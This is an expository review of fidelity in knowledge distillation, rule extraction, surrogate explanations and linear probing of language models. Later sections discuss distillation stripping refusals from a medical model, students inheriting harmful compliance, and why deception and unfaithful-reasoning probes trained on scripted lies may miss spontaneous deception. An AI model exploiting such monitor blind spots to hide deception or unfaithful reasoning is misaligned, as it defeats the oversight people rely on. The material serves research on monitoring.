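Cui and Pei (2026) studied the effect in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* by using biomedical questions to distill GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into a smaller version. Students trained on single responses gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. But in a later experiment, 20 students that started from the same weights and learned from the same responses gave answers that varied slightly more than the teacher's. Small classifiers trained only on a teacher's top answers kept about the same uncertainty as the teacher. Single-response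 training can therefore make a student overconfident, but doesn't always.

Cui and Pei found that sampling more responses per prompt brought distilled students closer to their teacher, but at best about as close as direct fine-tuning, which uses no teacher. They measured how well the variation in a student's answers tracked the variation in the teacher's, using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match. R² rose from 0.071 with one response per prompt to 0.138 with five, and to 0.152 when they also weighted teacher and student by how consistent each was. Direct fine-tuning scored 0.151.

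A student can also learn only its teacher's uncertainty. When a language model gives answers with very different meanings to the same question, it is more likely to be making something up. Measuring this spread of meanings normally takes many samples. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the spread from a single activation, before the model writes anything. The teacher was the language model itself, sampled 32 times per question, and the student had between 0.6 million and 10 million parameters.

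They defined fidelity as the rank correlation between the student's predicted uncertainty and the spread of the teacher's answers, over 1,000 trivia questions. They then tested how well the student's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones. The score for this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50%. Across seven language models and many student settings, fidelity had a correlation of 0.65 with this score. For the three models that they examined further, the averages were:

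| Language model | Fidelity to the teacher's uncertainty | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.42 | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.32 | 66.0% |

Measuring fidelity this way doesn't require the correct answers, so it is an easy check to run before deployment. Phillips and colleagues recommend it and advise against relying on a student that doesn't track its teacher.

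However, high fidelity was not the same as good detection. With its best settings, the student for Llama 3.2 3B scored 73.7%, while the 32 samples it learned from scored 66.6%. The researchers suggest that the student smooths over a flaw in the teacher, which measures zero uncertainty when all 32 samples give the same wrong answer. Students outscored their teachers for four of the seven models on trivia, but for only one on MMLU, a harder set of exam questions. A simple probe trained on whether answers were correct did better than the distilled students on both sets (77.1% against 70.8% on trivia), though it needs correctness labels.

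### What a retained score can hide

A student that keeps its teacher's benchmark score may still have lost abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) sorts such losses into nine kinds, including calibration, robustness, privacy, refusal behaviour and the handling of rare cases. Its evidence for these losses comes from earlier studies. Wang also reviewed 50 distillation papers and found that they usually report the main score and leave these other properties to specialist work. Wang proposes that developers publish a statement of what each student lost.

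One of Wang's examples is a finding of "up to 62%" hidden discrepancy between models that analyse computer code and their distilled students. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) reports this figure from a test called MetaCompress. The test gives teacher and student the same unaltered input, although Wang describes the result as evidence about altered code. MetaCompress checks whether the two models give the same answer, how far their probabilities diverge, whether the student preserves the teacher's confidence and whether their calibration matches. The 62% is the highest figure across these checks and several models and tasks.

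The 62% most likely counts differences in probability or confidence rather than changed answers. On one of the two tasks, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the accuracies of teachers and students were all above 93%, so no pair could disagree on more than about 10% of items. On the other, finding security flaws, accuracies were near 60%, and even classifiers with independent errors would disagree on only about 48% of items.

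Awal and colleagues' attack experiments are easier to interpret. They took code that a model had classified correctly and searched for new variable and function names that would make the model fail, without changing what the code did. One teacher was 96.7% accurate and its student 93.1%. The attack succeeded on 16.9% of the teacher's correct answers and 48.6% of the student's, which makes the student about 2.9 times as vulnerable. This is the largest ratio in their results and appears to be the source of the paper's claim of a "285% greater" drop, though 285% greater would mean 3.85 times as large.

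Some students of a second teacher, however, resisted attacks better than the teacher did, and on the security task students and teacher differed little. Training on the relevant inputs may help. *Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* (2025) introduced MORPH, which also trains students on renamed code. A MORPH student of the first teacher failed under 33.2% of the same attacks, better than the earlier 48.6% but still about twice the teacher's rate. On the security task, however, MORPH students of the second teacher were less robust than students trained without renamed code.

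Language models are often scored by perplexity, which is cross-entropy on a different scale, and this can hide losses too. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted distilled GPT-2 models to favour truthful or ethical answers. Ethics scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 4.8%, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%. A developer who watched only perplexity would barely notice these improvements, and would be just as likely to miss a similar decline.

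Similarity in meaning doesn't show that a student has fully copied its teacher either. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), distillation brought students' responses closer in meaning to their teachers', yet an evaluator could still tell the models apart. The remaining differences can include style, formatting and cautionary language. For a safety tool, a missing caution may matter more than a change in formatting.

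### Refusals, safety filters and inherited traits

Refusals can disappear even when a student learns only from a teacher that sometimes refuses. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a student made by training Llama 3 8B, a general model from Meta, on the responses of the medical model Meditron-7B. On 50 harmful medical prompts, Llama Guard judged 33 of the teacher's responses unsafe, compared with 23 of the original Llama's and 43 of the student's.

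Copying the teacher would have moved the student from 23 towards 33, so imitation alone cannot explain the result. Further training of any kind may have weakened Llama's own refusals. A second student, trained on medical answers from another source, would help separate the effect of imitation from that of further training.

The small safety filters that da Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled from Llama Guard kept more of their teacher's performance. They caught adversarial prompts about as well as Llama Guard but did worse on a cleaner reference set. On 600 harmless prompts, the smallest language-model student raised false alarms 3.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard, a difference of about six prompts.

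The researchers did not intend these students to copy Llama Guard exactly. Some of the training prompts came from collections that contain only harmful requests, and the researchers did not accept Llama Guard's label when it marked one of those as safe. This suits a filter, but not an auditor looking for the harmful prompts that Llama Guard misses.

Students can also pick up unintended traits from training data that has no visible connection to those traits. In an example from *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), two students received the same harmful request. The control student turned it into a warning, while the other complied, although its training data had all been benign. One exchange doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that removing harmful examples from the training data may not be enough to keep a teacher's bad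 behaviour out of its student.

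## Should rules extracted from a network match the network or the truth?

A distilled student is usually another neural network, so it is no easier to read than its teacher. Since 1988, researchers have also tried to turn trained networks into decision trees or lists of if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and distinguishes pedagogical methods, which use only the network's answers, from decompositional methods, which derive rules for individual neurons and then combine them.

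### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN is a pedagogical method from the mid-1990s. Its inventors, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, wanted a tree that people could understand and that classified inputs as the network did. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples as they go deeper, because every test divides the remaining examples between branches. TREPAN can ask the network to label as many new ones as it needs. It works as follows:

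1. The network labels the training examples, and its answers replace the true labels.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where another test could raise fidelity most. It multiplies the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that only 10% reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.
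3. TREPAN generates random inputs that would reach that leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples there. The network labels them, and TREPAN looks for the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
4. TREPAN repeats steps 2 and 3 until each leaf almost certainly contains a single answer, or until the tree has 15 tests.

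TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so its random inputs can combine values that rarely occur together. It may therefore use some of the 15 tests to match the network on inputs the network will never receive.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The last column of the table comes from applying the formula for shared errors on yes-or-no tasks to the other columns.

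| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree grown from true labels (C4.5) | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Network's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm, on every task, and its protein-coding tree had 10 tests compared with 155 in C4.5's. The trees were less consistent in how well they described the networks. The promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was supposed to describe, and it repeated only 40% of the network's errors.

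### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules. These were accuracy, fidelity (usually measured by agreement with the network), consistency (whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way) and comprehensibility (how few rules there are, and how few conditions each one has). The criteria were still the prevailing standard when Zhou criticised them in *Rule Extraction* (2004).

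Zhou argued that rules often can't score as high as possible on both accuracy and fidelity. The argument has four steps:

1. The network gets some inputs wrong.
2. On those inputs, a rule can give the network's answer or the correct answer, but not both.
3. Switching from the network's answer to the correct one therefore raises accuracy and lowers fidelity, and switching back does the reverse.
4. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. If the rules are already more accurate than the network, as several researchers had found, perfecting their fidelity must make them worse at the task.

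Only the first step could fail, and people have less reason to examine a network they know is perfect.

Suppose a network flags suspicious transcripts of AI agents at work, and someone extracts three rules from it. They test the rules on 100 transcripts.

| Rule | Transcripts covered | Flagged by the network | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the agent deletes logs, flag | 10 | 10 | 10 |
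| 2. Otherwise, if it installs software, flag | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| 3. Otherwise, pass | 70 | 2 | 3 |

The rules agree with the network on 10 + 18 + 68 transcripts, so their fidelity is 96%. They are right on 10 + 5 + 67, so their accuracy is 82%. Changing rule 2 from "flag" to "pass" raises accuracy to 92% but lowers fidelity to 80%. The corrected list is a better filter, but an auditor needs the original because it shows that the network flags almost every agent that installs software, usually by mistake.

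Zhou argued that the answer depends on the goal. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, people want accurate, readable rules and the network is a tool for finding them, so they should ignore fidelity. Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to help people understand the network, and there they should ignore accuracy. Zhou calls accuracy useless for this second goal, which goes a little too far, because readers needed the promoter tree's accuracy to work out from the published figures how few of the network's errors the tree repeated.

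In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) found that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles (many decision trees that vote) compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity to the ensemble.

Bewley (2020) restates Zhou's two goals as a question in the title of *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*. Bewley writes that if the aim is to interpret the black box, a surrogate that generalises better than the original is "an actively bad result" because it can hide the original's limitations.

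Bewley extends the argument to agents that act over many steps. There are no correct actions to score an agent against, so the reward it collects replaces accuracy. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous, because a small difference in one action gradually leads the surrogate and the original into different situations, and a tester has to choose whose situations to compare them in. In an earlier study by Bewley's group, the largest decision trees matched car-driving policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

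### Exact rules

Some decompositional methods, such as NN2Rules (Lal and Mithal, 2022), produce rules that always match the network. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. For each such neuron, NN2Rules lists the combinations of inputs that make the total positive, then carries those conditions forward through the layers.

Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a tiny network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not ripe. The first neuron adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, adds 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5. The second adds 3 for red or 2 for yellow, adds 2 for small or 3 for medium or big, and also subtracts 5. The network classifies a tomato as ripe if the two outputs sum to at least 1. Each neuron outputs 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other tomato. The network therefore reduces to the rule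 that a tomato is ripe if it is red and not small.

Real tasks need far more rules. Lal and Mithal trained networks with only nine hidden neurons on four public datasets. One network predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, and describing when it predicted yes took 12,802 rules. The list is this long partly because the algorithm processes features in a fixed order and can split one rule into several. Keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example cut the list to 553, with 99.2% fidelity.

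Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity on the network's errors. On a dataset about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, a simplified version of TREPAN agreed with the network on 95.1% of test examples but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong. These percentages fit a test set with just 13 errors, of which the tree repeated 5, so the second figure is imprecise. Shortening the exact list had a similar effect on a dataset about nursery-school admissions, where dropping 38 of 280 rules left overall fidelity at 98.5% but cut fidelity on the network's errors to 53.1%. Rules that apply to no training example may describe the unfamiliar cases where the network fails, so deleting them may not be safe.

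Another approach is to change the network. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) adds a penalty during training that favours networks that small decision trees can match. An outside auditor can't do this because it requires control of the training.

### A close match that predicts badly

For networks that predict quantities, Eshbaugh measures fidelity with a linearity score. It is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the best linear surrogate reproduces:

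linearity score = 1 − (average squared gap between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's predictions)

A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear formula, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing the network's average prediction. The score is calculated without the true values, so it measures only fidelity. Accuracy here is R² against the true values.

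On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, meaning the linear surrogate captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. Measured against the true costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.67 for the surrogate, and 0.78 for a plain linear model trained on those costs. The surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, but the network's R² was only 9 points higher than the plain model's.

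That explains how the surrogate could lose the network's advantage over the plain linear model, but not why it did worse than that model. With ordinary least squares, a linear surrogate does worse than a plain linear model on the fitting data only if the network's errors follow a linear trend, which the surrogate copies. If this roughly holds for the test data too, such a trend accounts for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. The result may therefore reflect this particular network as much as linear surrogates in general.

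In the third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 both for those homes and for the highest-income 10%, which the network had never seen. The surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's on the middle group (0.718 against 0.519) but smaller on the high-income group (0.841 against 0.927). An auditor who judged the network by its surrogate would have underestimated the network's error on the high-income homes, and the unchanged linearity score would not have revealed the problem.

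### Local surrogates and misleading fairness

A surrogate can also explain a single decision. LIME, a popular method, makes many altered copies of one input and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights indicate which features mattered. LIME's developers used it to show that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

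LIME's linear model only has to match the original model near one input, so its fidelity there is little evidence of how well it matches on other inputs. LIME's fidelity also isn't always high. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison of methods that rank features by importance, in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model and LIME often did worse.

Sullivan also cites research on "fairwashing", in which an explanation makes a biased model look fair, and critics who argue that current fidelity measures can't catch misleading explanations. A misleading surrogate can still have high fidelity. Suppose a lender's model approves 450 of 900 applicants from one group and 10 of 100 from another. A surrogate gives the same answers, except that it approves 40 of the applicants the model rejected from the smaller group. Its fidelity is 96%, and it approves half of each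 group. Measuring fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem, since it is 100% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller one.

Checking each group separately doesn't help when the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs for different reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and said that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations. A surrogate can also hide bias, for example by using postcodes to imitate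 a model that does use race.

Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's predictions agree with the original model's, from internal fidelity, which is how closely the two models agree in the way they reach those predictions. A common test of internal fidelity is whether both models rank the features in the same order of importance. ProPublica's surrogate could have matched all of the original model's predictions and still ranked the features differently.

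### Why not use the readable model?

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models from the start. Rudin argues that any explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. People therefore can't fully trust the explanation or the model it is meant to justify.

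NN2Rules shows that extracted rules can agree perfectly with the network, but this hardly weakens the fidelity objection. People can use a short exact list in place of the network, and a list of 12,802 rules explains very little. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes the opposite side overall but acknowledges that recent work on computational complexity supports the objection.

The argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin says they usually are when the data consists of meaningful features. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data.

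Sullivan replies that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles never interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect the result. Leaving them out shows which factors matter. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution counted deposits from roads only within 5 km, but counted those from farms over much greater distances. This simplification overstated how much of the pollution came from farms, which was the question at issue, and the modellers later removed it. On this view, a surrogate may be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the answer to the question people are asking.

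This answers Rudin's claim that imperfect fidelity is enough to reject an explanation, but it doesn't justify the methods in common use. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods often fail this test too. The lender's surrogate fails it because all of its errors bear on fairness.

A more practical objection is that readable models may not be available. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, writing in *AI & Society*, ask what people should do if post-hoc explanations don't work and interpretable models don't scale. Rudin's best examples involve data such as age and number of past crimes, and Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. No list of rules comes close to matching a frontier language model, so people who want to understand one can't replace it with a readable model.

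## What does an accurate probe show about the model it reads?

Even without a readable replacement for a language model, researchers can still train probes on its activations. The most common kind is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, it computes

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training sets w and the constant b. With h = (3, 1, 5), w = (1, −2, 0) and b = −0.5, the score s is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a 62% probability of "yes". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher that probability.

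A probe with high accuracy on new examples invites three different claims about the property:

- It is readable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The model represents it: the activations encode this property, and not just something that tends to accompany it.
- The model uses it: later layers depend on it to produce the output.

An accurate probe shows only that a property can be read from the model. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example. An accurate probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. The standard tests for these stronger claims come from research on grammar in 2019 and 2020.

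### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe for parts of speech could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired the real task, which had 45 possible labels such as "singular noun", with a control task. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar does not help predict these random labels, so the probe has to identify the word and remember its label.

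selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorised most of the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first.

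If so, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the new probe looked the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an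 average of 28 points of AUROC in one model and 26 in another.

Sometimes the shortcut is elimination. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model choosing a route through a symbolic environment also represents the routes it rejects. In an exploratory test, a decoder could identify the rejected route by decoding the chosen one and ruling it out. Sion then built pairs of environments that differed in which rejected route continued, while the model's choice and the activations marking the candidate routes stayed the same. A decoder relying only on the choice and those activations could be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which isn't reliably better than chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model represents only the chosen route, because a probe can also fail when it is too weak or has too little data.

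### Information the model never needed

A layer can also encode a property that plays no part in the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one comparison, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.79% accuracy from a network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.93% from its ordinary counterpart.

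Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still nearly equal and above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, in which networks decided whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. A probe still detected the letter well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller activations. Large language models have much more room for irrelevant information, so probes will probably find many properties in them that have no effect on a given output.

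### Removing the information

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence:

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations.
2. They removed the classifier's direction from every activation. If w has length 1, the new activation is h − (w · h)w.
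3. They trained another classifier on what was left and removed its direction too, repeating this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They measured how well BERT predicted words from the stripped activations.
5. They compared this with removing the same number of random directions, since any deletion may do damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
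|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing information about a word's broad part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. This is good evidence that BERT used that information or something closely tied to it. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted nearly the whole activation, and random deletion was almost as destructive.

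In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing random directions. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task it is performing.

Later work has refined the removal step. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two newer methods. Random deletions did more damage than targeted ones in two of three cases with the original procedure, and in none with the newer methods.

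As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the direction that a single probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this proves little. Suppose an activation stores the same fact twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The model fails if its later layers read the first copy, and is unaffected if they read the second. The information is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needed it.

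Jiang tested this on models trained for tasks such as counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a retrained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. One pretrained model lost only 0.02% of its task accuracy from such a deletion, but almost all of it when Jiang removed everything a linear probe could find. The two pretrained models in the main comparison lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy after full removal, but under 3% after matching random deletions. Full removal still leaves any information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

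### Where readability and use separate

People sometimes use language models in place of survey respondents, which makes the model itself a surrogate. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) examined what Mistral-7B, an open language model, encodes about groups such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their answers to Pew Research Center surveys and the distance between the model's activations for them. The correlation between these two distances shows how faithfully the model's activations reflect the differences between groups in the population.

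To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, Robbani copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another and checked whether the predicted answers moved towards the first group's real answers. The last column below gives the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the copying did nothing.

| How the groups differ | Fidelity of the internal map | p-value for causal use |
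|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Only the effect for race and political ideology is significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the internal map for that combination is one of the least faithful. Swapping the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

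A probe on one small part of the model came 21–31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did. This doesn't establish that the model contains good information about the groups and doesn't use it, because averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still, and the probe was very poor at ranking groups on individual questions. The causal tests also covered only one model and changed one layer at a time, so they could have missed some use of the information if other layers held copies of it.

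Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a high-scoring probe that gave them no way to control the behaviour. They tested BAGEL, a model with separate paths for understanding and generating images, on text-only problems. In the understanding path, a probe on the full activation distinguished navigation problems from logic problems at least 99.9% of the time, and a probe limited to one direction scored 73%. Deleting that direction did not reduce performance on spatial tasks more than on logic tasks. Deleting 16 directions reduced performance more on logic-type tasks (32.3 points) than on spatial tasks (19.7 points). In the generation path, deleting a single direction reduced performance on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the others.

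The 99.9% partly reflects vocabulary, since navigation problems contain words like "left" and logic problems contain words like "true". Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a probe on navigation problems alone to predict whether the route ended ahead of or behind its start. The probe was 82.5% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. On another model, Emu3, probe accuracy was 90.4%, although Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the same set of navigation problems correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, the probe was most accurate on Emu3's first layer, so the probe itself may have computed part of the answer.

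Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations instead of deleting it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) tested 60 combinations for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of them, the direction that best predicted the concept was different from the one that best steered it.

Probe accuracy may still give some hint of whether a direction influences the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Deleting directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while deleting one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the direction that scored 0.632 predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance. But these results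 cover only three models, and Jiang's objection applies to the two null results.

### Truth, belief and deception

The same gaps affect probes meant to detect when a model is lying. Sharks are older than trees, but a model might have learned the opposite. Its belief here means the answer it consistently gives when nothing in the prompt rewards a different one.

| The model writes | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? |
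|---|---|---|
| "Trees are older than sharks" | Yes | No |
| "Sharks are older than trees" | No | Yes |

The first statement is an honest mistake, and the second could be a lie even though it is true. A probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" should flag only the first.

Labels for what is true and labels for what the model believes are the same wherever the model's beliefs are correct, so a test set of well-known facts can't show which one a probe has learned. If the model is wrong about 10% of the statements in a test set, a probe that labels 97% of them correctly must misreport the model's beliefs on at least 7%, because it can share the model's errors on at most 3%.

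It is also unclear how much models rely on the directions that predict correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing activations along a refusal direction changed whether a model refused, but pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. The few answers that changed were mostly to the same borderline questions, and the direction of the push made little difference. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that steering on 512 arithmetic problems corrected some answers and spoiled others. Steering at more points mainly increased the number of answers it spoiled.

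Deception is harder to label than falsehood because nobody can look up what a model believes. A common solution is to instruct models to lie and label their outputs as lies. But a probe trained on these examples may learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception. Kirch and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed worse when their training text did not come from the monitored model's own behaviour, and predicted that current deception probes may fail on spontaneous deception.

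In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested whether probes transfer from scripted to spontaneous behaviour for a related problem, unfaithful reasoning, in which the reasoning a model writes is not what produced its answer. For the scripted examples, they instructed seven models to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards. Probes trained on these did not transfer to examples that people had labelled as unfaithful, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The researchers also made examples by adding a hint that changed the model's answer but that the model did not mention. Probes trained on those transferred, but only for some models and data sources.

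Their results also show how a detector of wrong answers can score well as a detector of unfaithful reasoning. In the human-labelled data, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers. Knowing only whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 69.6%, higher than the best specialised metric's 65.1%. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning scored 78.2% overall, but only 67.9% among wrong answers, where detecting that an answer is wrong no longer helps.

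### Does a monitor need more than prediction?

Someone running a monitor could reply that causal use doesn't matter. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a probe that reliably flags requests for help with biological weapons is useful even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" school of interpretability that also judges methods by results on measurable tasks.

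In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes transferred from one model to another kept most of their performance, while steering directions lost more of their effect in most model pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that the causally important directions were mostly weak predictors of where a route ended. A monitor restricted to directions the model uses could therefore be less accurate.

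A probe used as a monitor has to be reliable on the inputs it will meet in use. Suppose a deception probe actually detects signs of role-play, which appear in 95% of scripted lies and 5% of honest answers. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 95%. If only 10% of spontaneous lies contain those signs, the probe will miss the other 90%, and a test on scripted lies would not reveal this.

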